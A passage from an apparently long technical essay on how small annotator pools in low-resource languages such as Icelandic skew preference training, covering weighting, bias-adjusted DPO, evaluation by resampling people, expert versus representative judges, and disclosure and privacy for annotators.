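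The standard group average weights each person by 1/(τ² + V), so extra labels increase a person's weight only until that person's own preference is clear. A would get 17% of the weight and the newcomer about 3%, compared with 12.5% each under equal weighting, and the gap would be −0.39. Seven people give only a rough estimate of τ. If the builder's estimate is 0.25, the true value could easily lie anywhere from 0.16 to 0.55, but A's weight would stay between 15% and 21% across that range.

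#### PEBS corrects how people use a rating scale

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applies partial pooling to reward models, using PRISM's ratings, which run from 0 to 100. Some people rarely go above 60 and others rarely go below it, so the same rating can mean different things. Raj first trained an ordinary reward model on everyone's preferences. For each of 1,394 raters with at least six ratings, Raj then fitted a straight line that converts the model's score into that person's rating. Partial pooling moves each line's slope and offset towards the average.

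| How the model's score becomes a rating | Typical error on new ratings |
|---|---|
| No conversion | 27.13 |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each person | 23.73 |
| Separate lines with partial pooling | 23.33 |

The last figure is 8.58% below the error with one line for everyone. Most of the gain comes from the offsets, since partially pooling them alone reduces the error by 7.46%. The gain falls to 5.88% on conversations left out of the fit. Partial pooling does worse than the common line when a person has given about three ratings, but better once they have given five. Separate lines need 20 ratings per person to match the common line. Partial pooling also increased the error for 28.1% of raters, and Raj recommends checking how it affects minority raters with unusual views.

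PEBS corrects for differences in how people use a scale, but it leaves a dominant preference in place because it cannot change which answer comes first. Each personal line has a positive slope, so it keeps scores in the same order. If the reward model scores the coined word above the borrowed one, every personal line does too, including the line for C, who usually prefers the borrowed word. Raj proves that the order stays the same and finds the same accuracy on preference pairs, 68.34%, with and without the personal adjustment.

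Raj also used the corrected scores to relabel the preference pairs, then trained new models on them. Accuracy for people outside the training data rose by 8.81 points in one model and 12.90 in another. The result about order does not apply here, because the training labels change. But PRISM's largest contributor gave 144 ratings, so no one could dominate its average. PEBS also gives people with more ratings more weight in that average, so in the seven-person pool it would move everyone towards an average that A largely determines.

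#### Eight psychiatrists

There is at least one example from a pool as small as Iceland's might be. Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, asked eight clinicians to rate five possible answers to each of 57 questions about psychiatric practice, collecting 657 sets of ratings. They turned these into comparisons and fitted a Bradley–Terry model with two extra terms per person:

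P(i over j, for annotator a) = σ(offset(a) + slope(a) × (r(i) − r(j)))

The slope measures how sharply an annotator distinguishes good answers from bad ones. The offset raises or lowers the chance of picking the first answer in the comparison, whatever its quality. If a preference project recorded the order on screen, the offset could capture an annotator's habit of picking the left-hand answer.

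Neither term depends on what the answers contain, so they can't represent a liking for coined words. Lamparth and colleagues wanted to preserve legitimate disagreement between experts and used the result to evaluate models. Their work shows that a project can fit such terms with eight people, but they didn't test whether the fit comes closer to what other clinicians would choose.

### A bias term for a named feature

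To correct a taste, the annotator term has to depend on the feature that the person likes. Ferrara and colleagues do this in BA-DPO, short for bias-adjusted DPO. The builder first declares a feature that software can detect, such as the coined word. Each annotator k then gets a coefficient θₖ, and the loss on a label becomes

loss = −log σ(u + θₖd)

Here u is the usual DPO gap between the chosen and rejected answers, and d is 1 if only the chosen answer has the feature, −1 if only the rejected one has it, and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the language model and the coefficients together, and the builder discards the coefficients afterwards.

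Each label pushes the language model with a strength proportional to σ(−u − θₖd). At the start, u and θₖ are zero and every label pushes with a strength of 0.5. Suppose A's coefficient then rises to 2.20 while u stays at zero. A choice of the coined word now pushes with a strength of 0.1, and a choice of the borrowed word with 0.9. A chooses the coined word nine times as often as the borrowed one, so the pushes cancel. The model still learns about accuracy and grammar from A's labels, but they no longer move it towards *tölvupóstur*.

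The other six people's choices also cancel once their coefficients reach −0.85. BA-DPO therefore leaves the model using the coined word as often as it did before preference training, which is half the time in this example. This rate matches neither A's preference nor the estimate for the group.

This is another form of the earlier limit, because the labels fit equally well whether the shared preference goes into the coefficients or the language model. Ferrara and colleagues explain that in their experiments, training put it in the coefficients because they started at zero and had a separate, much higher learning rate. A builder who changed those settings could get a different model from the same labels.

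#### What the experiments found

In the main experiment, Ferrara and colleagues took 7,177 pairs of English answers and signed many of them with first names that signal gender and race (Black or white). Sixty simulated annotators, in three groups of 20, judged the pairs partly on quality and partly on the names. All three groups favoured women's names on average, but one leaned against the Black-coded names that the other two favoured.

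| Small model (0.5 billion parameters) | Probability of a woman's name | Probability of a Black-coded name |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| BA-DPO, one coefficient for everyone | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| BA-DPO, with individual differences | 0.54 | 0.60 |

In both the small model and an 8-billion-parameter one, BA-DPO removed 81–95% of the change that DPO caused, with no loss in quality according to a separate reward model. A single coefficient for all annotators did almost as well as individual ones, because the language model never receives the annotator's identity and so can't learn how annotators differ.

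Individual coefficients are still useful for auditing a pool. In a simulation, they closely matched the planted biases, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.98. But the simulation generated its labels with the same formula that BA-DPO uses to analyse them, so this was an easy test.

The researchers also used the real labels in MultiPref, in which each pair has labels from four of the 227 annotators. Ordinary DPO made the small model's answers 96 tokens longer on average, and BA-DPO removed about half of that increase. Removing half may be right, because a longer answer is sometimes better and nobody knows how much of the preference for length was bias.

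The builder also has to know what to declare. When the researchers declared only the gender signal in the names, BA-DPO removed just 28% of that bias and left the other bias almost untouched. Similarly, a correction for coined words will do nothing about A's preference for formal greetings. Word lists can detect coined words, but software may struggle to recognise formality in a small language.

Small contributors can also cause a problem here, because the best-fitting coefficient is infinite for anyone who picks the coined word in every relevant pair. An annotator with A's taste who had judged only 12 such pairs would do this 28% of the time. Ferrara and colleagues put no penalty on the coefficients, but a small project could use partial pooling to keep them from becoming extreme.

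#### Setting the rate directly

BA-DPO can also aim for a chosen rate. The labels leave the overall level open, so the builder can set it without making the fit any worse. If the starting model uses the coined word with probability p and the target is t, the language model's score gap should be

β × [log(t/(1 − t)) − log(p/(1 − p))]

With β at 0.1, p at 50% and a target of 38.6%, that gap is about −0.05. The model would then use the coined word as often as the seven annotators choose it on average. Ordinary tuning on the equal-person gap of −0.47 would instead cut the word's use to 0.9%.

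Ferrara and colleagues show that this can work without any new labels. They took small models that DPO had already biased and had each answer 3,000 new prompts. They then made pairs of answers that differed only in the name and trained the model on them with a fixed offset. The probability of a woman's name fell from 0.96 to 0.50 on average. The theoretical offset was too weak and left the probability at 0.74, so the researchers had to calibrate the offset by trial.

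An Icelandic builder could make similar pairs by swapping *tölvupóstur* for *ímeil* and correcting the endings. This would work even if A had supplied every preference label, as long as a panel of other speakers set the target.

### Separate models for people or groups

A builder can train separate reward models for different people or groups instead of correcting for A's taste. A's model would have a gap of +2.20, and a model for the other six annotators would have a gap of −0.85. The two models would describe the annotators better than any single score could, but the builder would still have to decide which one to apply to users who never labelled anything, and most users are in that group.

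Averaging the two models equally gives +0.67, almost the same as the pooled gap that the builder was trying to correct. Treating A as a group gives one person the same weight as the other six annotators combined. Averaging by headcount gives −0.41, the same result as assuming that the seven annotators are a fair sample. The MinMax-DPO method mixes the groups' models to minimise the largest loss to any group. This can protect a real minority of speakers, but with seven annotators it may protect only A's preferences.

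Letting users choose would be better. A new speaker could pick the answer they prefer in each of a few pairs, as in the earlier work on personal weights, or the software could offer a setting for formal or everyday vocabulary. Either method would give answers that suit A's taste to the people who share it. The builder would still need a default for users who do neither.

Finding groups of annotators automatically is hard without a record of who gave each label. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that hidden types of annotator can be identified from rankings of three or more answers, but not from comparisons between two. The Icelandic data falls between these cases, because volunteers chose the best of four completions and left the other three unranked.

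Keeping annotators' identities helps but may not be enough. Ferrara and colleagues tried a method that sorts annotators into types and trains a model for each. They simulated 60 annotators in three equal groups, but the method put 54 to 58 of them into a single type. They used their own version of the method, so the original might do better. A pool of seven would give any such method far fewer annotators to learn from, and C's 250 labels include only about 12 pairs that differ in the word for email.

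### Borrowing strength from other languages

A builder who needs fewer local labels can afford to be stricter about who supplies them. Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, train a model on several languages so that it will adapt quickly to a new one. Ordinary multilingual training looks for settings that work well across all the languages at once. Their method looks for settings that work well after one more training step in a given language:

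meta-loss(w) = average over languages of L(w − α∇L(w))

Here w stands for the model's parameters, L is the preference loss in one language, and α is the size of the practice step. The method takes a practice step on one batch of preference pairs, measures the loss on a fresh batch from the same language, and adjusts the starting parameters to reduce that loss. The builder then trains the adjusted model on the target language's labels.

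With only 100 preference pairs in the target language, the method raised win rates by up to 33.4% over the baselines. The languages used for earlier training did not have to be related to the target. For French, training first on Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi worked about as well as training first on four Romance languages. The method's advantage shrank as target-language data grew, and with 40,000 pairs in French, Catalan or Romanian, ordinary multilingual training was slightly better for the larger of the two models.

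These target languages have far more resources than Bodo or even Icelandic. Most of the data came from Okapi, a collection in 26 languages derived from English instructions, and separately trained reward models judged the results. No native speakers took part in the evaluation, and the datasets don't identify annotators, so the experiments don't show whose preferences the adapted models learned.

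Faster adaptation could even make a dominant annotator's effect worse, because a model that can learn a language's preferences from 100 pairs can also learn annotator A's from 100 pairs. It helps only if those pairs are spread across many people. If 20 people judged five pairs each, and every pair differed in the word for email, the typical error would be at most 7.5 points, about half the error with the original 5,000 labels. Labels from other languages can teach general preferences, such as accuracy or clear structure, and the few local labels can be used mainly for choices that only local speakers can make.

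### Choosing a correction

Few of these methods have been tested on pools as small as seven annotators. Lamparth and colleagues fitted their model with eight people, but they didn't use it to train a language model. BA-DPO's experiments used 60 simulated annotators and 227 real ones, and RE-PO's used the same 227. Raj's main result comes from 1,394 raters and was replicated on the 100 in PluriHarms. Simulations of the method's accuracy also go no lower than 100 raters.

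None of these experiments gave one person 60% of the labels, so the recommendations below for fewer than ten people rest mostly on the calculations above. Equal weighting needs the least new evidence because its effect on influence follows directly from the loss, though how well it works still depends on who the annotators are.

| Annotators | Overlap | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| One | None possible | Ask a small panel of other speakers about the features that matter, then set the model's rate for each one directly. Without a panel, describe the result as one person's preferences. |
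| Two | None, with separate subjects | Have both people judge some of the same pairs before correcting anything. |
| Two | Shared or randomly assigned pairs | Measure how they differ and weight them equally, but look for a third person before treating the average as typical. |
| Three to ten | None, with separate subjects | Reassign some pairs across subjects first, because weights cannot correct a subject that only one person labelled. |
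| Three to ten | About 100 shared pairs, at least 20 of them differing in each important feature | Weight people equally if all have given a few hundred labels. Otherwise use partial pooling. Add a bias term for any strong taste that the earlier checks found. |
| Dozens | Random assignment or some shared pairs | Use partial pooling, with bias terms for known features. Train separate models only for groups defined in advance that have several members each. |
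| Hundreds | Several people per pair | Individual bias terms and personal or group models become practical, with a stated default for new users. |

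## Evaluating the model and saying whose preferences it learned

After training, someone has to judge whether the new model is better than the old one. In a small language, the people who supplied the training labels are the obvious judges because they know the task and may be the only people available, but they will tend to like whatever the model learned from them.

In the seven-person example, ordinary tuning produces a model that uses the coined word for email 99.9% of the time. Suppose the builder compares it with the starting model on prompts where the starting model used the borrowed word and the answers are otherwise equally good. The new model wins 90% of these comparisons if annotator A is the only judge, and 66% if all seven judge in the same proportions as before. But if speakers in general resemble the seven annotators counted equally, they would prefer the new model only 39%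 of the time, and the first two win rates would wrongly suggest that tuning had improved the model for most people.

OpenAI's early project had this problem too. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes how the same contractors supplied the training labels and carried out the main evaluations. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. That change makes the evaluation more independent of the training labels, but a contractor who likes a certain style will probably still like it under the new instructions. The unscreened contractors were a more useful check because they had supplied no training data.

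### The Icelandic legal summaries

An evaluation can count a model's learned preferences as quality even when no annotator judges the results. *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* describes an attempt to train two open models to summarise rulings of Iceland's Supreme Court. The models were GPT-SW3, a small model trained on Nordic languages, and the larger Llama 2. The court publishes its rulings online with summaries by lawyers. The researchers first trained the models to imitate about 2,000 of these summaries, then tried DPO and RLHF.

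In each preference pair, the lawyer's summary is the preferred answer and the model's own summary is the rejected one. Nobody compared the two summaries to decide which was better. Harðarson (2024), in *Aligning language models to professional domains using preference training*, an earlier master's thesis on the same project, explains that the method assumes the model can't outperform a human expert. The preferences therefore belong to whoever wrote the court's summaries, and the paper doesn't give the number of writers.

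The researchers evaluated the models with ROUGE, an automatic score that measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with the lawyer's summary of the same ruling. They also asked an attorney with over five years' experience to rank five models' summaries of 25 rulings and mark each from 1 to 5.

| Model and training | ROUGE | Attorney's average rank (1 is best) | Icelandic | Legal accuracy |
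|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-SW3, imitation only | 0.283 | 2.36 | 4.04 | 2.68 |
| GPT-SW3, then RLHF | 0.269 | 2.20 | 3.96 | 2.56 |
| GPT-SW3, then DPO | 0.338 | 3.68 | 3.24 | 1.96 |
| Llama 2, imitation only | 0.306 | 3.52 | 2.92 | 2.04 |
| Llama 2, then DPO | 0.314 | 3.24 | 2.88 | 2.52 |

Of the five models, GPT-SW3 trained with DPO had the best ROUGE score but the worst average rank from the attorney. If the researchers had relied on ROUGE alone, they might have released it. The test rulings were new, but their reference summaries came from the same source as the preferred answers in training, so a model could score well by imitating the surface of the court's style without getting the law right.

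The paper's abstract reports that preference training improves legal accuracy. The attorney marked Llama 2 higher for accuracy after preference training, but marked both preference-trained versions of GPT-SW3 lower than the version without it. The conclusion does say that the improvement was not consistent.

It is also hard to know how far to trust a ranking that comes mainly from one judge. GPT-SW3 with RLHF ranked ahead of the imitation-only version by 0.16 of a place. If the attorney had ordered the summaries at random, a gap at least that large would appear about three times in four. Two other legal experts ranked the summaries of five of the rulings and gave the DPO version of GPT-SW3 an average rank of 3.2, against the attorney's 4.2 for the same five. They put Llama 2 without DPO last instead. The researchers name the small number of experts as a limitation and suggest that it would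 have been better, though expensive, to collect human feedback before making the preference pairs.

### Resampling people

A better evaluation uses speakers who supplied no training labels, and enough of them to show how much speakers differ. Holding out some annotators' existing labels for testing can't replace this, because the finished model writes new answers that somebody has to read.

Suppose 20 new speakers each compare the old and new models on 20 prompts, and the new model wins 57% of the 400 comparisons. The builder can estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the data and seeing how much the result varies:

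1. Draw 20 names at random from the 20 speakers, with replacement, so that some names come up twice and others not at all.
2. Take all the judgements of each person drawn, counting them twice if the name came up twice.
3. Calculate the new model's win rate.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If speakers differ as much about the two models as they do about the word for email, the range will be roughly 45% to 69%, so the old model could easily be better. Drawing 400 individual judgements instead of 20 people would wrongly treat the judgements as independent. The range would then be about 52% to 62%, and the builder would announce an improvement.

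Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how much this matters using a dataset in which 123 people all rated the safety of the same 350 conversations. They then simulated one model that matched the human responses and another with 30% of its responses randomly altered, so a good test should find the first model better. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value (the chance of so large a difference if the models were equally good) was 0.019 when they drew raters separately for each conversation and 0.045 when they drew whole people. With only 20% of the responses altered, drawing raters separately detected the difference in accuracy with 25,000 ratings, while drawing whole people did not detect it even with 50,000.

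As with training labels, adding people helps much more than lengthening sessions. For a margin of error of five points either way, the builder in the example would need about 111 people judging 20 pairs each, or 154 judging five each. The second plan needs 770 judgements instead of 2,220. Each person also does so little work that the plan might be feasible for a small language, since Sainz and colleagues attracted far more than 154 Basque speakers in two weeks. Each person should judge a different selection of prompts. If everyone judges the same few, the builder has to resample the prompts as well.

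Bootstrapping can't make up for a tiny panel. With two judges, each sample contains the first judge twice, the second twice, or one of each. With one judge, every sample is the same, and the calculated uncertainty is zero.

### Experts or a cross-section of speakers

A builder who needs 154 judges could recruit teachers, editors and translators, or people who together resemble the language's speakers. The same choice arises when recruiting annotators, and people disagree about it, with good reasons on both sides.

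The best argument for experts is that speakers can be wrong by their own standards. The six annotators who usually picked the wrong phrase for letters to the tax office would presumably want the right one if they knew it. Asking a thousand more people like them would make the wrong answer look better established. Experts also tend to be consistent. *Bias in, Bias out* (Cui, Huang and Adel, 2025) describes how trained specialists with detailed rules produced consistent labels for early language datasets, at a small to moderate scale. Crowds of online workers later made datasets much bigger but raised concerns about quality. For a language with few annotators and a model that still gets endings wrong, a few careful specialists may seem the obvious choice.

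Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, argue that much disagreement about preferences isn't error. They cite an analysis of two public preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples, with pure mistakes explaining fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. They compare building a preference dataset to running a survey. The builder should decide which population the data are meant to represent, set quotas for different groups, and reweight the answers if some groups are still missing. An expert may know more about grammar, but has no special authority over how warm a condolence message should be.

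A single expert can help least with political questions. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of young Malaysians about the special privileges of the Bumiputera, a category that covers Malays and other indigenous groups. In the survey, 49% wanted to keep the privileges and 48% wanted equal treatment, so about half would disagree with whichever answer the expert preferred. Among Malays, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia favoured equal treatment.

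Expertise can also mislead people about language itself. Cui and colleagues divide annotation bias into three kinds that can reinforce one another: bias from the instructions, the annotators, and the cultural assumptions behind the task. For example, when annotators who didn't know African-American Vernacular English labelled toxic language, they often marked friendly expressions in it as hateful. An expert who writes the guidelines and then labels by them could make a similar mistake about a regional dialect, and would make it very consistently.

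Formal qualifications don't always make annotators more reliable, either. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a guide to documenting annotation work, describes a project on tweets by young people involved with gangs in Chicago. Local people with ties to the community read the tweets quite differently from social work graduate students trained for the task. In another case, medical experts were more likely than other people to say that a text stated a medical relationship when it didn't, because they already knew the relationship was true.

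Each side is right about different questions. Trained people should decide on spelling, case endings and technical accuracy, because speakers mostly want the same thing there and some are better at recognising it. For those questions, the attorney in the Icelandic study was a sensible choice, though several attorneys would have been better. A cross-section of speakers should decide on tone, humour, manners and politics, where there may be no single right answer.

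Some questions fall between fact and taste. An editor can correctly report that *mér langar* is not standard Icelandic, but it is a question of manners whether a chatbot should use it when replying to someone who just did. The builder can test such cases by showing speakers the expert's reason and asking them again. If most change their minds, they had made a mistake and the expert's label should stand. If they understand the reason and still disagree, the builder should treat their choice as a matter of taste.

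### When several answers are acceptable

The usual comparison makes people choose one answer even if they would be happy with either, and a representative panel doesn't fix that. Chua and colleagues removed this constraint by letting people mark each answer as acceptable or not. They took 107 prompts on topics from Malaysian online discussions, had language models write three answers to each, and asked three people per prompt to judge them. The 20 participants included Malay, Chinese, Indian and indigenous East Malaysian people.

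The three people accepted more than one answer in 70% of cases. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more of them. Chua and colleagues call the majority-supported answers that don't win "hidden consensus", because training towards a single winner would discard them. For example, on a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three accepted pragmatic advice about corporate life, and two also accepted an answer explaining the tension between national identity and business habits.

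The 79% is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, because participants accepted 65% of all answers. If each of them had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two majority-supported answers. So the figure shows that people were willing to accept several answers, but not that they agreed on which ones. Their written reasons are better evidence that at least some of the losing answers had real support.

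A second result has a similar weakness. Picking one winner per prompt gave the answers in position A 57 wins, against 36 for B and 14 for C, even though B had the most acceptances overall (220, against 212 for A and 193 for C). Forty-four prompts had a tie for first place, so a tie-breaking rule that favoured A could be enough to produce its lead.

The sample was also small and not nationally representative. The researchers selected 44 of the 53 people who registered, and 20 remained after quality checks and other filtering. They assigned prompts at random, so people from one region often judged questions about another.

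Chua and colleagues are still right that tuning can erase the pool's diversity by amplifying small majorities. For questions of taste, a builder should therefore let annotators mark both answers as acceptable, and ask the evaluation panel whether each answer is acceptable as well as which is better. In the email example, these judgments could show that most people who prefer *ímeil* don't mind *tölvupóstur*, in which case the problem matters much less.

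### What to publish for each language

To judge claims about a model's preferences, readers need to know who supplied those preferences. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the public documentation of six families of language models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. The companies were fairly open about what annotators did but published little about the annotators' backgrounds, selection or training. They tended to disclose less in recent documents than in older ones.

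The table shows what a builder could publish for one language. The counts follow from the earlier example, which capped each person at 750 labels. The other entries are invented.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Headcount and size | 7 annotators, 2,750 labels, 2,150 pairs |
| Top-1 and top-5 share | 27% and 82% |
| Effective number of annotators | 5.3 |
| Overlap | All seven judged the same 100 pairs, and two annotators agreed on 70% of them on average |
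| Dialect and background | All native speakers, most with degrees, nobody over 65, few from outside the capital |
| Recruitment and incentives | University mailing list, hourly pay, limit of 750 labels each |
| Instructions | Full text, including whether to follow a rule or give a personal opinion |
| Annotator IDs | One random code per person, used for all their prompts, comparisons and reviews |
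| Evaluation | 154 other speakers, five comparisons each |

Community Alignment is a good example to follow. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that the median annotator completed 26 conversations and the most active one 249. It also includes the instructions, which told annotators to give their own opinions and ignore what the company might value. Labels given under such instructions can count as the annotators' own preferences, whereas labels from annotators who follow a company's rules mostly reflect the company's preferences.

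The random codes are the most useful item for other researchers. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) recommends publishing each annotator's labels, preferably anonymously, so that users of the data can decide how to combine them. Unless each annotator has the same code on every item, nobody outside the project can calculate the shares, resample people or refit the model without A. Pandita and colleagues found few datasets they could use, partly because public benchmarks often leave out such codes.

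The description of the model should then match the table. It is accurate to say the model was "trained on the preferences of seven Icelandic speakers, two of whom supplied 55% of the labels", but calling it "aligned with the preferences of Icelandic speakers" would need support from the 154 others.

### Privacy in a pool of one or two

Publishing each annotator's labels is usually fairly safe. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) makes this case for medical data. The annotators are typically professionals who have agreed to take part, and identifying them takes a lot of prior knowledge and effort if their codes are random and only loosely linked to workplaces and times.

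In a small language community, many people already have that knowledge. If a project has one Bodo annotator who works at a university, colleagues will know who it is. If there are two annotators, each can recognise their own labels and so work out which are the other's. Prompts can also identify people, since only one volunteer may ask about both inheritance law and herring. Background information makes identification easier, and *CrowdWorkSheets* advises extra care when publishing it. Even among Chua and colleagues' 20 participants, some demographic categories contained only one person. The researchers kept names and contact details separate from the data they analysed.

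The usual way to reduce the privacy risk when a model learns individual people's preferences is to add annotators. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) discusses this remedy and shows that a model can learn from 5,002 annotators, but it adds that real privacy would also require combining the predictions for different people. A builder with two annotators can't usefully enlarge the pool or combine predictions.

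Headcounts, shares and incentives can still be public, because they don't reveal anyone's preferences. The builder can leave out exact times and any background category with only one person in it, and let outside researchers analyse the individual labels under an agreement instead of publishing them. Before agreeing to any release, annotators should see how their own record would look. If there are only two annotators, both have to agree, because publishing one person's labels can expose the other's. Some annotators may prefer to be named and credited.

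Withholding the labels doesn't fully protect a sole annotator, because the reward model has learned that person's preferences and anyone who can use the model can find out what they are. Someone who knows the annotator could give the model pairs of answers about religion or a local election and see which score higher. It is safest not to ask a sole annotator for preferences on such subjects. Little would be lost, since one person's preferences on these subjects are also the poorest guide to what other speakers want.
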